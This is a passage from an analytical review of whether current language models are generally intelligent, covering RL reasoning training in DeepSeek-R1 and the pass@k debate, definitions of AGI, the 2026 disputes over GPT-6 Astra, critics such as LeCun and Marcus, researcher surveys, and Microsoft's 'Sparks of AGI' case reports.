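The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with RL alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model had to put its reasoning and its answer in a set format, but this training included no human examples of good reasoning. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million in all.

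Both companies tested their models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. The scores below are averages for a single attempt at each problem.

| Model trained with RL | Score | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.4% | GPT-4o, a different OpenAI model | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | The same model at the start of RL | 15.6% |

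DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence about RL because it follows one model through training. OpenAI gave no score for o1 before RL, so other differences between o1 and GPT-4o may explain part of the gap. Some of DeepSeek's gain also came from a change outside the RL algorithm. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped at that point.

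As training went on, R1-Zero's solutions grew to thousands of tokens. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly started to use "wait" much more often. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as reasoning that had emerged without instruction, though it built on pretraining. They acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out.

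The gains were uneven. R1-Zero wrote text that was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and had limited ability in general writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in several stages that alternated between imitation and RL. One stage of RL on reasoning tasks raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, from 74.1% to 83.8%. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2 and rose to 92.3 only after later stages that included general writing and rewards for preferred answers. Similarly, OpenAI's raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics and data analysis but not for some language tasks.

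### Many attempts with the base model

An AIME score for one attempt cannot show whether RL taught a model to solve new problems or made occasional successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of its k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

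pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 2% chance per attempt gives a pass rate of 2% with one attempt and over 99% with 256.

This measure can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before RL | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
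| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on mathematics. The trained versions scored much higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of problems with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some instruction training.

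In a separate run, the researchers followed one model during RL. The share of training problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that RL had concentrated the model's attempts on solutions it could already produce and had eliminated some rarer ones. They also calculated how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and the base model appeared likely to write such solutions itself, but they checked only two problems.

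The base model may have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning in at least one solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

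Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. A model can therefore learn new ways of solving problems after pretraining. But the result doesn't show whether RL can produce them, because R1 may have got its methods from RL or from its much larger base model.

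### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change their result. A few weeks later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published a reply called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On mathematics tasks where the original model already did well, RL sometimes narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

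ProRL is good evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with, but DeepSeek had already trained the starting model on R1's solutions, so it was not a base model. Part of the gain may also have come from learning how an unfamiliar puzzle works, which is a smaller achievement than learning a new way to reason.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL could create new abilities out of old ones by teaching a model to perform small steps reliably and then combine them into long solutions that the base model never produced. Gains on each step multiply, as with the five-token answers described earlier. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If RL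 raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time.

In this example, RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before. The two sides of the dispute may therefore be describing the same change, one at the level of individual skills and the other at the level of whole problems.

To learn the steps, the model still needs problems on which it sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, standard RLVR gets no reward from it, and these are the problems that most need a new approach. It argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones, can overcome this limit. This would explain why Yue's result is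 so common but not inevitable. The base model limits which problems can be solved at the start of RL, but learning to solve those can make harder ones solvable.

### How the gains grow with compute

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve that levels off:

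R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the average reward on problems held out from training, R₀ is its value before RL, and C is the compute spent on RL. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model has achieved 75% of the gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid.

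The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it closely predicted the rest. Their best method had a ceiling of 0.61, the highest of the methods they tested. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later editions cover this work, adds that a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth of the RL compute.

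These results suggest that both the starting model and the training method affect how much RL can improve a model. They also qualify the path claim, since more RL on a fixed set of tasks eventually stops helping. But the ceiling applies to one model, one method and one kind of problem. The held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the curve cannot be used to predict whether the model will improve at anything else.

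### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton want to go much further than adding reinforcement learning to a language model. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that learning from human data is nearing its limits, because developers have used most of the best text and imitation cannot take a system beyond what people know. They think future agents should learn continuously from long streams of their own actions and observations. Rewards should come from effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a language tutor, instead of from a rater who guesses in advance whether the advice is good.

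One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million of its own. The example supports the value of learning from experience, but it weakens the case against human data because AlphaProof needed the human proofs to get started.

Sutton raised a more fundamental objection to language models in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He considers a goal essential to intelligence, and he does not count predicting the next token as one, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He also argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen. Ordinary use does not correct the model's weights when its advice fails.

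The objection is strong against base models but weaker against models such as R1, because RLVR gives them a goal during training and corrects them when they miss it. Yet this learning stops when the developer releases the model, and a checker for mathematics supplies only a small part of the feedback that an animal gets from its surroundings. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct.

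Patel suggested that a language model could at least be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted this in principle, but said that methods built on human knowledge had always lost in practice to ones that scale better, as he had argued in "The Bitter Lesson". His best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed its predecessor without training on human games. But a model that started by producing random text would almost never prove a theorem, so it would rarely get the rewards that even random play gets in Go.

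Karpathy answers Sutton on this point by arguing that pretraining makes an agent's first attempts good enough to earn some reward. But he also told Patel that RL was a terrible method, though better than the ones before it. His objection was that a single reward at the end strengthens every step of a successful solution, including the wrong turns. The group-average method described above has this weakness. Karpathy's criticism suggests that progress may need better ways of learning from experience, as Sutton says, even if pretraining remains the right place to start.

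Silver is now trying to do without pretraining. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a company formed two months earlier. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a planned "superlearner" that will use no pretraining or imitation. In September Fortune (2026) reported that six cofounders had joined, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company does not appear to have published experimental results yet. If such a system learned mathematics or language from experience alone, that would refute Karpathy's view that RL needs a substitute for evolution, but it would not show that language models lack general intelligence.

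### What this means for the core claim

The core claim can mean that a base model already reasons in a general way and that RL only makes this visible. InstructGPT and the pass@k results are the best evidence for that reading. But a model that finds a valid solution once in 256 attempts, and cannot identify which attempt it was, does not have the ability in the way a competent person does. A user would need a separate checker to find the right answer.

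A more modest reading fits the experiments better, in which pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and many of the individual reasoning skills, and RL makes them reliable enough to combine. Every successful system discussed here that reasons in language began with pretraining, and larger starting models gain more from RL. Reliability is still important, because reasoning over many steps is impossible without it. The core claim is therefore more plausible for language models after RL than for base models. But the evidence is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. R1 scored lower on open-ended requests after reasoning training, which is a reason to doubt that the improvement automatically carries over to everything else.

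## Arguments and expert opinion on whether present models are generally intelligent

In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level general intelligence. In September, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Many researchers disagree. The dispute is partly about what the models can do, but in large part about what "general intelligence" means and what would count as evidence of intelligence in a machine.

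### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, matching human performance isn't enough, and the system has to work with little supervision. If physical jobs count, a program without a body may never reach "most". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out that labour markets, wages and regulation determine which work is valuable. If nurses' pay rose enough, an unchanged program that could do office work but not nursing might stop being AGI.

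OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans this refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates breadth and performance separately instead of setting a single threshold. A general system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of mental tasks, and "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The next two levels are set at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks and treated autonomy as a separate question. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI.

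*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the San Diego article, requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" for general intelligence (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. This is the easiest of the definitions to satisfy, apart from DeepMind's lowest level, because it sets no minimum for the number of domains or the level of performance.

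Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. An agent scores highly only if it does well in many environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find K for every environment. The formula also includes no threshold for general intelligence.

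François Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score systems against a list of human abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra under these definitions

Brockman said that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. According to Information Age, he thought Astra's ability to control a computer was particularly important, since it can fill in forms and work through spreadsheets. Computer use is relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI because much paid work is done on computers. But AGI Society lists OpenAI's own scores for Astra as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test. These scores do not show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work.

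Astra's status changes with the standard:

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's "emerging" level | Yes, since ChatGPT already did in 2023 |
| Breadth with sufficient depth | Yes, if Chen and colleagues are right about earlier models |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Possibly, but this needs comparisons with skilled adults on most mental tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Not on present evidence, and no if physical work counts fully |
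| Every mental task a person can do | Probably not |

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He didn't give an example. His prediction is plausible, but it wouldn't rule out general intelligence under the looser definitions.

AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposed tests. One is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another, from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, consists of ten very different tasks, and success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The only evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities. AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements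 of different systems. For example, OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly. He did not say that Astra can do everything he can, and he finds that it lacks a creative spark.

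Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have an interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips. Altman was less enthusiastic and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles he published for the company this year focus less on a future AGI than its charter did. Chen and colleagues give reasons for their claim, so it deserves more attention than these statements.

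### The argument from behaviour

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had already claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI was here. Their main reason was that language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

Chen and colleagues argue more systematically. Quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* give most of the steps:

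1. People are generally intelligent and pocket calculators are not. Such clear cases can give the term a meaning without an exact boundary.
2. We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
4. We should not demand more of machines than of people.
5. Present models behave in ways that would easily convince us in a person's case.
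6. The best explanation is that they too are generally intelligent.

Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, explains that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the expert tier.

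Conversational ability is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems. In a 2025 Turing test in San Diego, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. The researchers had told the model to adopt a particular persona. A test that a machine can pass more often than people do measures imitation, which is not the same as intelligence. Performance at the expert tier is better evidence because olympiad problems have right answers.

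Some critics think the article's conclusion doesn't match its opening definition. The article starts with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that it later calls requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. If AGI is defined by human tasks, it is hardly biased to include those that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Defenders can keep the argument by dropping the opening definition and requiring only breadth and depth, but then it no longer shows that models can do nearly everything people can.

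The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that people have general intelligence. This objection is less damaging because the main conclusion compares models with people. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, told Johnson that models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do.

### Whether the mechanism matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that intelligent behaviour does not prove that a system is intelligent. In principle, a huge look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that size does not matter once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour. He adds that language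 models prove such a system can be much smaller.

But that addition assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. And size does matter in choosing the best explanation, because a model that answers new questions with limited storage must be doing something more general than looking up replies.

Maudlin's other, better point is that when a person answers a hard question, part of our evidence is that a human brain produced the answer. Similarly, a shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but she should look more carefully if she knows that the shop also sells convincing imitations. The same behaviour can therefore be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, and treating it that way need not be a bias.

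In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that intelligence is the only explanation available for human behaviour, because we do not fully understand how the mind produces it. Language models' behaviour has another possible explanation, since engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci concludes that a claim of AGI needs behaviour that this known mechanism cannot fully explain.

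That standard is too strict, because no machine whose designers completely understood it could meet it, however capable it was. "Predicting tokens" also describes what training rewards, but not how the network does it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but this doesn't explain how someone solves an equation. Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego authors, told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Present models have also had reinforcement learning, so prediction is only part of their training.

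Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, also in *Nature*. Marcus published a longer version on a blog as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues weakened the term to mean good results on tests. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula does give higher scores for competence across many environments. But the formula sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it cannot show that present models fall short.

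Their evidence that similar behaviour can come from different processes is more useful. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including new ones, but this did not show that they could reason about people in other ways. In a recent comparison, language models and human evaluators often agreed on whether a news source was reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident answers, a difference that did not show in the cases where they agreed.

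Marcus and his co-authors also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because the figure is a forecast and companies can be slow to use a capable system. Months later, Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 also made their claim that flexibility remains elusive look less secure.

Salvaggio calls the whole approach circular, because engineers train models to produce the signs of intelligence and philosophers then treat those signs as evidence. This is a good objection to Turing tests and to any other test that rewards fluent writing. It is weaker for tests where success does not depend on the impression a model makes, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

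### Uneven abilities

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic, so an examiner can learn a lot from a short test. Language models sometimes solve the hard problem and fail the easy one, or answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. A score on a human exam is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

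The demand that we judge machines as we judge people has a serious problem. We accept weak evidence of general intelligence from people because we already know which human abilities occur together. To judge a machine equally fairly, we would need to test many more abilities separately.

Chen and colleagues reply that people have blind spots too, including false memories and perceptual illusions, and often state the resulting errors with confidence. One reader of Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can usually describe the limits of her knowledge, and that her mistakes would probably fall outside those limits. A model's mistakes are harder to anticipate. This matters to anyone who has to rely on its answers, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks general intelligence.

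In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that AI will probably depart from the human pattern by combining superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. They reject the idea that machines approach the human level along a single line. If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant proof is good evidence of whether a machine has general intelligence.

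### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two separate things. It gives the model knowledge, and it also makes the model intelligent, because patterns in the text lead the network to develop small algorithms for tasks such as in-context learning. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the "cognitive core". Such a model would look up facts and would identify which ones it lacked.

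Karpathy thinks a core of about a billion parameters could eventually be enough for a productive conversation, compared with about a trillion parameters for leading models when he spoke in October 2025. He argues that large models use most of their capacity for memorising because their training data is poor. He says much of it consists of stock symbols and other junk, and a typical page is nothing like a newspaper article. Patel suggested that the core might be smaller still, because a recent 20-billion-parameter model was already better than the much larger original GPT-4.

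Nobody has yet isolated such a core, and Karpathy presented it as a goal for research. When he wrote a small chatbot program called nanochat, he used his own method to synchronise eight processors. Coding models kept recommending the standard method and misunderstood his code. He attributes this to the models having memorised too much about how programmers usually do things. A sceptic could say that a system with a general ability to reason would have read the code and noticed the difference. Both explanations fit the anecdote. A small model that knew little but could reason well about unfamiliar problems would be much better evidence for such a core.

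Karpathy accepts some form of the core claim but not the arrival claim. He said that AGI was about a decade away because models could not yet do the work of an intern. He based the figure on his experience of earlier predictions and offered no calculation. His list of missing abilities included using a computer, which Brockman now presents as one of Astra's strengths, so at least one item has improved a great deal in a year.

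### Recombined text

Critics of language models have called them "stochastic parrots" since a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. On this view, a model recombines pieces of its training text without understanding them and must fail when a problem is truly new. Several readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued in statistical terms that models can interpolate, or fill gaps between known examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them.

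Another reader replied that this distinction breaks down when data have many dimensions. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 training examples each have 1,000 independent features. A new example falls between the lowest and highest known values of any single feature about 98% of the time. The chance that it does so for all 1,000 features is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. Almost everything a network does with new data is therefore extrapolation in the mathematical sense, so it makes little sense to say that networks cannot extrapolate.

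The calculation refutes the statistical argument but not the suspicion behind it, because a model could extrapolate in the technical sense and still produce nothing that a knowledgeable person would find original. Another reader thought that models only interpolate, but that most of what people do, including most science, is interpolation too. If so, the objection would distinguish language models from a few great scientists and artists, but not from most people.

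### Text without experience

Hassabis initially preferred games partly because he thought text lacked grounding. Chen and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that language records a great deal about reality, and that a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a language model that correctly predicts that a glass would break if dropped on stone but not on a cushion has a small world model of glasses.

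They also argue that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But Hawking lost the ability to move as an adult, after learning about the world with a healthy body, so his case shows that intelligence can continue without movement, not that it can develop without it. Will Conner wrote on Daily Nous that the real concern is that an intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking did all his life.

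Critics also point to failures. A correspondent at Leiter Reports cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. The possum looked fine, but the labels pointed to the wrong parts. Another reader thought this was an engineering problem, because developers had often trained the vision components separately and attached them to the language model later. That explanation is plausible, and better training on images could test it.

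According to the same discussion, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Written opinions leave out some of the reasons that influence judges, so a model cannot learn those reasons from the opinions, and adding a camera would not supply them. The example shows that text omits part of what experienced people know, but it does not show that models lack intelligence, since the students have the same weakness.

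### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun has for years opposed the claim that large language models are a path to general intelligence. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. He later supported this by calculating that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 50 times as much data as a large model. The model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes per second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes.

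But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from data. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, while text is written to inform. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence. They do have touch, hearing and the ability to act, so the comparison is a better argument for experience in general than for video.

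LeCun has also argued that generating text token by token is bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If the chance of a fatal error at each token, e, were 0.001, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions to competition mathematics problems ran to thousands of tokens, and most were correct. Fatal errors must therefore be much rarer than one in 1,000 tokens, at least on such problems, partly because the model checks its work.

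LeCun's alternative is a system that learns how the world changes and uses this to plan, as MuZero did within games. It would learn from video and other observations, and predict a simplified description of what comes next instead of every pixel. The 2022 claim no longer describes the leading systems exactly, because developers now train them on images and with RL as well as on text. LeCun would say these additions are still too limited.

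He has since turned against the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept and questions whether people are truly general. It proposes aiming for adaptability instead, and suggests that world models would help a system plan and take on tasks without new training. This undermines some common arguments on both sides, because if people are specialised too, a machine can match them without being general, and a lack of generality is not a defect unique to machines.

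Sutskever's position falls between LeCun's and the optimists'. In 2023 he said that a network learns a world model when it learns to predict text accurately. The Yale Review reports that in late 2025 he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. The two statements are compatible, because a network can represent much of the world and still use that knowledge badly in situations that differ from its training.

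### Learning that lasts

A model can learn something within a conversation, but its weights do not change, so it starts the next conversation from the same point unless the software supplies notes or other records. Karpathy compares the context window, which holds the current text, to working memory, and the weights to a hazy memory of something read long ago. People somehow transfer the events of a day into long-term memory, probably during sleep, and he sees no real equivalent in language models.

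Patel illustrated the gap with Llama 3, a model from Meta. Its 70 billion parameters store about 0.07 bits for each token of pretraining text, while each token in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. He said one possible solution is to train models with RL over many sessions so that they learn to keep useful information. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models still start every session with an empty context window.

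Chen and colleagues answer the related complaint that models need far more examples than children do. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed one year. This is true of playing chess, but if general intelligence includes the ability to learn new things, the master who needed one year has more of it.

How much a lack of lasting learning matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories and still reason, talk and solve problems, so it need not rule out breadth and depth. It is a much bigger problem under the definition in OpenAI's charter, since few employers would keep someone who had to relearn the job every day. Written notes can help both people with amnesia and models, but following a note is not the same as having practised a skill.

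### What surveys of researchers found

Individual experts disagree, so surveys are a better guide to opinion in the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published one in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

People often cite this result against the claim that present models are generally intelligent, but the question was about whether current approaches would lead to general intelligence. The question was also ambiguous, because a researcher who expected larger base models to fall short and reinforcement learning to make up the difference could have answered either way, depending on what they counted as "current approaches". The survey is now 18 months old, and its respondents had seen little of what reinforcement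 learning would add.

The research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. When the question was about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably automate every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording.

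The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happened, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction on other subjects, said 2047. These dates do not contradict Chen and colleagues, who use a much lower standard, but they are hard to reconcile with Huang's announcement unless he also meant a lower standard.

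Forecasters have often predicted progress too late in areas where language models turned out to be strong. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected machines to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT could write passable ones in 2022. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute now thinks its median expert is underestimating progress on benchmarks.

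This record is a reason to doubt late forecast dates for particular tests. It is a weaker reason to doubt late dates for AGI, because the panel's standard covers every non-physical occupation, and a system would not meet it until even its weakest abilities were good enough. The surveys show no consensus among researchers that AGI is here or that scaling alone will produce it. Those researchers could be wrong, and none of the three surveys had them examine a present model and judge whether it was generally intelligent.

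## Case reports: early GPT-4 and the mathematical proofs of 2026

Some researchers have argued that a model is generally intelligent by describing closely what it did. These descriptions resemble case reports in medicine, which are detailed accounts of single patients. A case report can establish that a drug sometimes causes a rash, but not how often it does. Similarly, a report of a striking performance by a language model can establish that the model sometimes performs that well, but not how often. The best-known reports are about an early version of GPT-4 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

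### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper on GPT-4. They had used a text-only version of the model while OpenAI was still developing it. Because its training data might have included the questions on standard tests, they made up new tasks in drawing, programming, mathematics and other subjects, and often followed an answer with further questions. They considered this approach closer to psychology than to machine learning.

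In the most famous example, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams by typing commands for shapes and coordinates. The result was crude but recognisable. They repeated the request twice over the following month, and the drawings improved as OpenAI continued to train the model. They also removed the commands for the horn, altered the rest of the code, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back, which it did in the right place. This test is more informative than the drawing, because the model had to work out from the coordinates which shape was the head.

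Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, so that they would share the weight of the laptop, with the bottle and the nail on top. An earlier version of ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on the nail.

GPT-4 did much worse when it had to plan ahead. The researchers asked for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense in reverse, and ended with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". A person would probably have tried several first lines before choosing one. GPT-4 also struggled with sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. With single-digit numbers, it got 58% of 100 such sums right when it answered immediately. When the prompt told it to write out the steps, it got all of them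 right, even with numbers up to 40. Bubeck and colleagues attributed these failures to GPT-4 having no chance to revise, a weakness that RL has since reduced.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who included reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The weaknesses listed in the paper are serious by that definition, since they include poor planning and an inability to learn continually, as well as confident mistakes. Bubeck and colleagues also admitted that their method was subjective and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

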